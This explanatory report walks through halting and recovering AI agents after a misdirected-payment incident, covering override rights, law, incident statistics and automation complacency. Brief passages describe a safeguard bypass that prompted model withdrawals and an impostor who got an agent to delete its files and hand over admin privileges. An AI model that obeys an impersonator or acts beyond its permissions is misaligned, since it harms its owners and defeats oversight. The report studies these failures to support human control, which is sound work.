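5. Preserve the logs. Before anyone corrects a record, staff copy the agents' transcripts, the invoices and the supplier file as it stands. The NCSC recommends keeping the agents' transcripts together with access logs and network traffic, if possible in a form that nobody can alter. If a clerk simply typed the old account numbers back in, the company might lose the evidence of which agent changed them and when.

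6. Reverse or compensate for what the agents did. Staff restore the four account numbers, cancel the haulier's payment and deal with the consequences of the actions they can't undo.

A second person should call the bank about the £18,000 straight away, without waiting for the earlier steps on this list, because whoever receives the money will probably move it as soon as they can.

The order might also change if an attacker controlled the agents. Staff would then do better to revoke the credentials and cut the network at once, even if that left some jobs half-finished. Here the agents were probably only mistaken, so staff can reasonably let harmless steps finish first.

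### Why a stopped agent does not recall a payment

Once a bank has accepted a payment instruction from an agent, the bank's own systems move the money and the agent plays no further part. Revoking the agent's credentials therefore prevents new instructions but does not cancel those the bank has already accepted.

Staff's options depend on where the money is. If the harness is still holding the payment, they can delete it. If the bank is holding it until a future date, as with the haulier's £7,000, they can usually sign in and cancel it before the bank's deadline. If the money has left, the company has to ask its bank to request it back from the receiving bank, which may find the recipient's account empty.

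When staff can't reverse an action and restore the earlier state, they may still be able to compensate for it with a new action. The supplier in Leeds is still owed £18,000 for its work, so the company will probably have to pay again, to the right account, and bear the loss if it can't recover the first payment. Nobody can unsend the four emails, but a clerk can call each supplier with a correction. Bookkeepers have long corrected their own mistakes in a similar way, by leaving the wrong entry in the ledger and adding an opposite one, so that a later reader can see both.

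With four wrong numbers among hundreds of right ones, it is better to correct the four by hand than to restore everything from a backup. Restoring last Friday's supplier file would also erase a week of genuine changes. The backup should still be kept as evidence of what the four numbers used to be. *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, recommends keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't reach, which is good protection against mass deletion.

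The company could prepare for this by listing a reversing or compensating action beside each tool it gives its agents. The entry for "change bank details" would be "restore the previous number and call the supplier". If nobody can think of an adequate action for a tool, the tool needs a hard gate or should not be available to agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out unsupervised payments.

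### What the person taking over must receive

By Friday lunchtime the workflow is in a safe state, but 19 of the 60 invoices in the batch the agents began on Thursday are still unpaid. A clerk who takes over needs to know what the agents were trying to do, what they had and had not finished, and what they had promised other people. A handover record for the batch might look like this.

| Part of the record | Invoice example | Where the information should come from |
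|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay all correct invoices due by Friday evening | The company's approved instructions |
| Work done | 41 of 60 invoices paid, one of them to a false account | The bank's records, checked against the harness log |
| Work pending | 19 invoices, six of them awaiting a reply from the supplier | The invoice system |
| Open commitments | A promise to pay a printer by four o'clock | The agents' sent emails |

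Open commitments are the easiest part to overlook because they may exist only in an email. The printer was told that the company would pay by four, and does not know that an agent made that promise or that the agent has since stopped.

The clerk should not rely on a record written wholly by the agent, even though the agent could produce one in seconds. Feng and colleagues point out that showing an agent's reasoning to its user helps only if the reasoning faithfully reflects what happens inside the agent. They also note that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the reader. A full transcript of 1,000 actions an hour would be useless to someone with 19 invoices to pay before the weekend. The harness can produce a better record by listing the actions it carried out and linking each to the document behind it.

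The record also needs to show what is still uncertain. If the bank has not confirmed a payment, the entry should read "unknown" until it does. Otherwise, a clerk could pay the invoice twice because it was marked "unpaid", or leave it unpaid because it was marked "paid".

### Keeping agent and person from acting at once

If a clerk starts paying invoices while an agent is still working through the same list, the company may pay some of them twice. Two clerks could make the same mistake, but they can talk to each other to avoid it.

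The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one person or agent work on an item at a time. When the clerk opens an invoice, the system assigns it to them, and the harness refuses any agent's request concerning that invoice. The harness must first block the agent, then confirm that no step is still in progress, and only then give the clerk control. If the clerk gets control first, the clerk and the agent may both be able to pay the invoice for a few seconds.

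In a partial takeover, the clerk might handle the four affected suppliers while agents continue with the rest. This keeps the department running, but is safe only if the lock covers everything connected with those suppliers. A lock on the invoice alone would still let an agent email the supplier or change its record. After Friday's incident, a complete stop is simpler, at least until staff know what the false invoices affected.

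A unique reference for each invoice also helps prevent double payment. If the clerk and an agent both submit invoice 2207, the payment software can reject the second request as a duplicate. With read-only access, the agent can't act, but it could still find the original contract with the haulier while the clerk decides what to pay.

### Conditions for restarting

There is little guidance on when to restart after a stop. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI, and none fully explained what to preserve or when operation may resume. In one careful restart he describes, Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, then trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had led to the government's order. Access returned in stages, and one of the models, Fable 5, was available worldwide again on 1 July.

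The invoice company can apply the same idea on a smaller scale. It should not restart the agents until:

- staff know how the false account numbers got in, and have closed that route;
- the supplier file, the ledger and the bank's records agree;
- someone has gone through the pending requests and scheduled jobs and deleted those that no longer apply;
- each agent has new credentials, with no more access than it needs;
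- a named person has approved the restart in writing.

Closing the route means replacing the broad allow rule with a separate, gated tool for bank details. Staff should test the fix by submitting a false invoice and checking that the harness holds the request.

Some agents also keep notes from one job to the next. Feng and colleagues observe that these notes can contain wrong inferences, which users should be able to correct. If an agent has wrongly noted that the Leeds supplier moved its account overseas, it may propose the same change again when it restarts. After a category 0 stop, a machine has to return to its initial state, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. For an agent, this would mean discarding the interrupted job and starting a new one from corrected records.

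Lifting the block should not automatically restart the agents. Otherwise, requests held over the weekend could all go through at once on Monday morning, including some that a clerk had dealt with by hand on Friday. Old requests should lapse, and the agents can make them again if the invoices are still unpaid.

The company might then bring back ten agents during office hours to read and match invoices, with no ability to pay anyone. If a clerk checks their work for a few days and finds nothing wrong, the other forty can follow. The agents should regain the ability to propose payments last, and the clerks would still have to approve each one.

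## Who may stop an agent: workplace authority and the law

The clerk who blocked the invoice company's agents that Friday had the right to order a stop. Another company with the same software might have given that right to an administrator, or never decided who had it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that when agents come inside purchased business software, either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might expect to control the kill switch. Some statutes require that people be able to stop an AI system, but few make clear who may stop it, and fewer still protect that person afterwards.

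### The parts of an override right

People use the word "right" for several legal positions, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in 1913. An override right combines three of them.

- The power is the ability to change the workflow. When the clerk orders a stop, the agents lose their permission to act and the administrators have to help.
- The claim is a claim not to suffer for using the power. The company owes the clerk a duty not to discipline, demote or dismiss them for an honest stop.
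- The immunity is protection against quiet removal. Nobody can take away the clerk's control, or make it useless, without telling the clerk and getting approval from someone outside the project.

The authority to stop an agent has little value if staff are afraid to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that operators may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct. For example, a clerk who holds up a genuine payment and costs the company a £400 discount may be criticised at the next appraisal, and colleagues may then be less willing to intervene.

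Protection from punishment does little for someone who has no power to act. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

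The immunity is the easiest part to lose without noticing, because it can disappear while the written policy stays the same. A software update could move the stop control to a screen that clerks can't open. A reorganisation could leave nobody in the role that holds the right. A manager could start counting each stop against a clerk's monthly output.

### Operators, other employees and people affected

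The operator is the person the company has put in charge of the workflow, here the accounts clerk. Operators need the fullest override rights because they may have to use all four kinds of override.

An employee elsewhere in the company may see a hazard first. For example, a salesperson might discover that the agents are emailing customers' statements to other customers. This employee may know nothing about the harness and should not take over the accounts. The power to pause the workflow and call the operator would be enough, but the employee needs just as much protection from punishment as the operator, and perhaps more, since stopping agents is not part of their job.

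People affected by a decision may not work for the company, like the supplier in Leeds whose £18,000 went abroad or a job applicant whom an agent has rejected. Perez observes that someone contesting a loan or a grade wants the decision reconsidered, not the model halted. Their version of the right is therefore a power to make a person review one case. However, somebody at the supplier was the first to know that the £18,000 was missing. What affected people know ought to count as evidence for a stop, even if they can't order one.

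### Perez's four questions

Perez asks four questions about stopping a machine and answers them for escalators and for process plants such as refineries. The last column of this table applies the same questions to the invoice company.

| Question | Escalator | Process plant | Invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once | The process, in a set order | An action, an agent or the whole workflow, but not a payment the bank has accepted |
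| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Whoever the company names, and also the firms that supply the model and the servers |
| On what evidence? | A danger anyone can see | Readings that cross limits set in advance | Whatever the company has decided, which may be nothing |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anybody's | Certified experts' and officials' | Clerks, suppliers and the model's developer each know a part |

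Each of the four answers may be a different person or firm, and Perez regards this mismatch as the central problem with agents. The party with legal authority to stop a system may lack the technical means. The person who recognises the danger may have neither, and the firm that profits from the system may have little reason to interrupt it.

His main example is the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic was technically able to cut off access, but almost everything else was in dispute, including whether the government should have such power over a commercial service. Anthropic argued that the safeguard bypass behind the order was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe systems, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

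A company can decide before an emergency how much evidence staff need to stop an agent. Gulf News reports that under OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, staff should pause the activity unless responders can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule lets staff stop an activity without first proving that something is wrong.

It is harder to ensure that staff understand what a warning means. In 2014, four workers died in a chemical release at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms had sounded in the control room, but staff wrongly attributed the high pressure to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes.

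### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study began with 1,480 incidents from a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

No stop occurred in 972 of these, or 80%. The definition of a stop is strict. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count the withdrawal as a stop because the harm was already over.

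Institutions stopped the system in most of the remaining 241 incidents. Companies and other private organisations halted systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something it required was missing. This was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

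The balance was reversed for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Where the harm was economic, as it would be with a misdirected payment, authority was the missing element in 92% of cases. The economic cases are probably a better guide to the invoice company's agent than the driverless cars, because an office agent works through accounts and credentials that an administrator can revoke. This suggests that the company should worry more about who may use its controls than about the controls themselves.

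These figures have several limitations. The database contains only reported incidents, and a quick stop that prevents any harm is unlikely to make the news. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' answers matched in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. He also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the answers had matched, and changed five.

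The split between authority and technology is especially sensitive to how Perez coded deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening for them is not technically feasible either, and he accepts that another reader might classify many of them as technical. The models also classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle, which suggests that the test for "possible" was lenient. However, Perez resolved other borderline cases against his own argument, and the main pattern held when he used only the incidents on which both models had agreed. It seems fairly safe to conclude that people rarely interrupt the AI harms that reach the public record, but the ratio of 506 to 126 is much less certain.

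### Refusing, recommending and pulling the cord

Employers and courts had to decide who may halt dangerous work long before AI. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above the factory floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Whirlpool sent the men home without pay for the rest of the shift and gave them written reprimands. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protected them, which lets employees refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them.

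This right gives workers a strong claim but very little power. The two men could refuse to go onto the screen, but the rule did not let them order Whirlpool to repair it or keep anyone else off it. An accounts clerk could not use the rule against an agent, because a misdirected payment causes no physical injury.

California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Since 2017, the state's refinery rule has required employers to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Perez notes the gap between the person who perceives a hazard and the person entitled to act on it, and expects it to be worse with agents. The refinery rule narrows that gap, but the unit keeps running if the operator ignores a recommendation. Leaving the decision to the operator makes sense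 in a refinery, where an abrupt halt can itself be dangerous.

Toyota's line-stop cord gives ordinary workers more authority. A worker who finds a problem on the assembly line pulls the cord, or presses a button on newer lines, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that section, then stops unless the team leader has dealt with the problem. A call for help therefore stops the line if nobody responds, whereas a refinery keeps running when a recommendation goes unanswered.

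Accounts work is closer to car assembly than to refining, since a short pause does little damage. The invoice company could let any employee raise an alarm that stops the workflow after ten minutes unless the clerk in charge has investigated and cancelled the alarm. But about 17 payments or bank changes could go through in that time, so an alarm about payments should stop the workflow immediately.

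AI law gives employees nothing like the cord. Perez finds that the instruments he surveyed rely almost entirely on what the regulated firm knows and leave out the bystander. California and Connecticut do forbid developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger, and the EU applies its whistleblower rules to reports of AI Act violations. But an employee who reports a problem still has to wait for someone else to stop it, and the two American laws do not cover companies that only use agents.

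### What European law gives the operator

The EU's AI Act requires a stop control for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (the firm that supplies the system) must design it so that a human overseer can disregard or reverse its output, and can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

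These articles cover only the operator's power, not the other two parts of the right. A deployer has to give an overseer authority, but Articles 14 and 26 don't protect an overseer who annoys a manager with a false alarm, or guard against the gradual loss of that authority. Perez adds that neither article settles who may order a halt or on what evidence, and that no public authority may use the stop button. The deployer also has to monitor the system using the provider's instructions, so it may have no independent way to recognise a risk. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) similarly finds that the EU's rules neglect the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in an organisation's governance.

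Perez proposes giving deployers access to the provider's test records and having them report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities at the same time, rather than to the provider first. The authorities would also have to evaluate the system and reach a reasoned decision by a deadline if a deployer gave them credible evidence. These changes would help a company that had spotted a fault, but the individual clerk would still depend on the company's own rules.

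None of this helps an operator yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as machinery. Even then, most agent workflows will fall outside them. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT*, a trade union's guide, lists the employment uses that count as high-risk: recruitment, screening candidates, monitoring performance, and decisions about the terms of employment. The list does not include matching invoices or paying suppliers. If the same agents also scored the clerks on their speed, the scoring would probably count as high-risk, but the payments still would not.

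The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, comes much closer to a complete override right. It covers work that people get through apps and similar services, such as food delivery. Article 10 requires platforms to have people oversee their automated decisions. As the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes, these overseers must have the competence, training and authority for the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". Article 10 also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job.

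The directive also gives overseers partial immunity from having their powers weakened. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce these automated systems or substantially change them. A platform could still weaken an overseer's powers, but it would be harder to do so quietly, at least if the change counted as substantial.

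The directive's scope is narrow, though perhaps less narrow than it first appears. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a business is a digital labour platform if it provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, does so at a recipient's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. This could cover businesses that people don't usually think of as platforms, and Matheson's *The Gig Is Up* (2024) advises employers with a mixture of gig and ordinary services to check each case. A courier firm whose agents assign jobs to riders would probably qualify. The invoice company would not, because it does not sell a service that consists of organising other people's work.

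Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch reported that in late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but a worker cannot normally rely on a directive against a private employer until national law gives effect to it. An overseer at a private company in Berlin who overrides an automated decision this winter would therefore have to look for protection elsewhere.

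### What the affected person can demand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement means review by someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

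Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the machine proposed. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case brought by a woman in Germany who had been unable to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so having a human involved later in the process was not enough to take SCHUFA outside Article 22.

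The judgment does not settle how much independent thought a human must add. The EDPS suggests that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should supervise the system as though it were acting alone. The briefing offers this as advice on good practice and expressly not as legal interpretation.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to all kinds of agent workflows, unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, but only when those workflows make important decisions about individuals. If agents wrongly freeze payments to a self-employed plumber, the plumber may be able to demand that a person look at the case. A limited company could not, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The clerk gains no right to stop the agents in either case.

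Other laws for affected people work in much the same way. The Platform Work Directive bans firing by algorithm. It also provides for human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. California's 2026 law on firings decided by AI alone concerns workers who lose their jobs. From January 2027, Colorado will let consumers request human review of adverse automated decisions about them, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". None of these laws gives anyone at the invoice company a way to stop an agent from paying the wrong supplier.

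A right to contest a decision can still expose a fault. Union Syndicale describes a 2024 Spanish case in which a worker got an automated dismissal reversed by using log data to show that an input error had triggered it. A company that learns one such decision rested on a bad record has good reason to check the others, and perhaps to halt the system while it does.

### Government stops and the AI Kill Switch Act

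Governments are also seeking their own powers to stop AI systems. Of the forty laws, policies and standards in Perez's survey, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. In Vietnam, the authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. Both powers could in theory apply to an agent workflow, but a workflow that pays invoices is unlikely to cause the kind of emergency the Korean law requires.

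The United States has no equivalent. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would create one. It would require developers to keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it after a serious incident. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but Perez notes that the order would stay in force in the meantime.

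Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. It would apply only to AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

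The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

Other American proposals also concern developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A 2026 executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked experts to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work, but it gave clerks and companies no new rights. Gulf News points out that asking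 for recommendations does not show that a reliable shutoff exists.

The invoice company is far too small for any of these American measures to regulate, but one of them could still stop its agents. If Homeland Security ordered a shutdown of the model they use, all fifty agents would stop at once, even if they had done nothing wrong. The company would have no say in the decision and might get no warning.

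### False alarms, pranks and impostors

If anyone can stop the agents, somebody will eventually do it for a bad reason. An employee might be bored, angry with a supplier, or mistaken about what the agents are doing. Railways have long had this problem with passenger alarms. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

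Making a stop control hard to find can also be dangerous. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would use them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Boston's transit authority ran a publicity campaign after the fatal accident at Davis station in February 2026. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February. This is encouraging, but one rescue cannot show that the campaign worked.

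Failing to use an available stop may well be the more common problem. Perez cites research on aircraft that approach a runway too fast, too high or otherwise out of position. The rules require pilots to abandon these landings, but pilots do so only about 3% of the time. His own incident study includes 340 cases in which someone could have stopped a system and did not. The study cannot show how often people stop systems needlessly, because it draws on a database of harms, which is unlikely to record many false alarms.

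Misuse should also be easier to control in an office than in a station. Employees have to sign in before pausing the agents, so the company will know who did it, whereas a prankster who presses an escalator's stop button can disappear into the crowd. London's railway byelaws punish people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause", and a company could adopt much the same test, disciplining employees who knew that nothing was wrong but not those who made an honest mistake. If the company punishes every false alarm, employees will soon stop reporting real problems.

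Limiting what each person's stop can do is another protection. On modern trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to somewhere safer. The invoice company could likewise let any employee pause the workflow for half an hour, and leave it to the clerk in charge to extend the pause, revoke the agents' credentials or restart the work. A needless half-hour pause would delay about 50 payments and bank changes, and most suppliers would not notice.

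The arrangement works only if the person who raises the alarm can tell that someone has received it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled an Underground carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The equipment worked, but the passengers saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An employee who pauses the agents and hears nothing may also do something drastic, such as unplugging a server halfway through a payment run. The clerk in charge should reply at once, even if only to say that someone is looking into it.

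Impostors are a more serious danger than pranksters. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. An employee who wants to stop the agents should therefore use a separate control that verifies their identity and can only pause the work. A criminal who stole the employee's password could then delay the company's payments for half an hour but not redirect them.

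## How staff become passive observers and why observers miss errors

The clerk who stopped the invoice agents that Friday had a working control and the right to use it, but learned of the problem from a telephone call from Leeds. Without that call, the false account numbers might have stayed in the supplier file for weeks, because nobody was checking it. Few companies decide that their staff should stop checking. It usually happens through a series of small and fairly sensible decisions, and by then the people in charge may be worse at spotting errors than anyone expects.

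### Delegation in small steps

In its first month with the agents, the invoice company might have a clerk approve everything. After 3,000 order lookups without a problem, the clerk lets lookups through automatically, then routine queries to suppliers, and then small payments to firms the company has used for years. A careful manager would agree to each step on the evidence. But nobody compares the latest arrangement with the original one, and a clerk who used to read every invoice may now read one in fifty.

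Software developers seem to have followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

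The fall from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 could mean that people check less as they grow used to the agent. Anthropic favours the explanation that they target their oversight better. Someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, since they can refuse the next request, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. There may also have been less to correct, and Anthropic reports that the agent's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled over the same months.

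The study can't settle the matter, because it counts interruptions without showing whether they caught errors. A user who interrupts 9% of turns may be stopping the worst errors or only changing their mind about a minor detail. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from cautious users leaving before they reached 750 sessions. Anthropic points out that Claude Code's settings at the time required approval for each action, so part of the change may be people adjusting a new tool to suit preferences they already had. Auto mode became the default for many users in August, so a later study of the same kind would be even weaker evidence about trust.

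Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each message led to about ten actions on average. If experienced users interrupt one turn in eleven, very roughly a hundred actions pass between interruptions.

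Users with more expertise often delegated more. Each message from an expert set off about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. This is only weak evidence that experts direct their oversight better, because a model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than they are.

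This division of labour is riskier than it sounds for accounts work. The clerk would certainly keep the planning decision, "Pay all correct invoices by Friday", but the recipient's account number is a detail of execution. Staff could therefore keep every decision that feels important and still hand over control of where the money goes, which is what a criminal cares about.

### How far one company has gone

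Anthropic is another organisation where agents now do a large part of the work. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rates its own AI research and development on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, the AI either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction.

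About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Other software reads the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

Anthropic says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any area it measured, so by its account people still supervise all of Claude's work. Besides the 50 cases, this supervision includes researchers watching the agents they have set to work. But the index records only that a supervisor exists, so a researcher who reads every result carefully would get the same rating as one who glances at the last line.

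Anthropic compiled these figures from its own records, and outsiders have examined them only in part. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

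### Bainbridge and the tasks left over

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising an automatic process is harder than it looks. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators had moved from running equipment to watching it run. She argued that designers automate a process partly because they regard people as slow and unreliable. They automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator.

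Automation usually leaves the operator with two jobs, watching for failures and taking over when one happens. People are bad at watching when very little happens. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process, and a person who only watches tends to lose both. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the parts that people do worst. An alarm doesn't fully solve the problem of watching, because someone then has to notice when the alarm has stopped working.

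At the invoice company, the agents handle the ordinary invoices and send the clerk the strange ones. A clerk who processed every invoice could recognise a strange one because they had seen several hundred ordinary ones that month, but their successor may know only the strange ones.

Bainbridge's argument shows that a clerk who monitors agents adds much less protection than the organisation chart implies. This matters most for rare and expensive failures, which are the reason for keeping a clerk. The argument doesn't show that companies should avoid automation, since errors can still fall overall. Suppose clerks working by hand send 1% of payments to the wrong place, while agents do so in 0.2% of cases and a drowsy clerk catches half of those. The company then has a tenth of the errors it had before.

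Psychologists have since studied the observer's difficulties in some detail. Observers' attention slips, they lose track of a process they don't run, and they follow wrong advice. These problems need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Attention when errors are rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators searching for submarines missed signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth built a test in which observers watched a pointer on a plain clock face move one step every second and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps. The test lasted two hours, with 12 double jumps among the 1,800 movements in each half-hour.

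Mackworth reported in 1948 that observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then stayed at roughly that level. The signal was just as visible at the end as at the beginning, and the observers had no other task.

Mackworth varied the length of the watch but not how rare the signals were. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested rarity in 2005, with a computer task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by the same group suggested that when targets were rare, people could still see them well but needed more evidence before saying one was there.

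The invoice company is likely to be at the far end of this range. If one false change of bank details arrives in a working week, alongside some 4,000 other gated requests, it is forty times rarer than Wolfe's rare targets. But an invoice is more interesting than a pointer on a blank dial, and a clerk can take as long as they like over it. The laboratory miss rates won't carry over to an accounts department, but the direction of the effect probably will, so as the agents improve and their errors become rarer, the clerk will find each one harder to catch.

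### Losing track of a process someone else runs

A clerk can be wide awake and still not know what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, an early form of decision software, could help to choose the route. There were five conditions:

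- the person decided without help;
- the software recommended and the person decided;
- the software decided but needed the person's consent;
- the software decided and acted unless the person objected;
- the software did everything.

Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to continue by hand. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than people who had been working manually. They could still report the basic facts in front of them, but they were less able to understand what those facts meant. Both effects were smaller in the conditions that kept the person involved in the decision.

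Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. This partly explains why reading a full log of the agents' activity is a poor substitute for doing the work. A clerk might read that six invoices are awaiting replies from suppliers, and recall the number correctly if asked, without realising that four of the suppliers have received the same odd query.

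The experiment used a short task and software that was primitive by today's standards. It measured how quickly people recovered from a failure that was obvious to everyone. If an agent paid the wrong account without reporting an error, the clerk would have to notice the mistake before correcting it.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when available evidence shows it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. All of them had gauges that were always accurate, and the researchers told them so. Half also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed a response. The aid was usually right, but on six occasions it failed to announce a needed response, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted.

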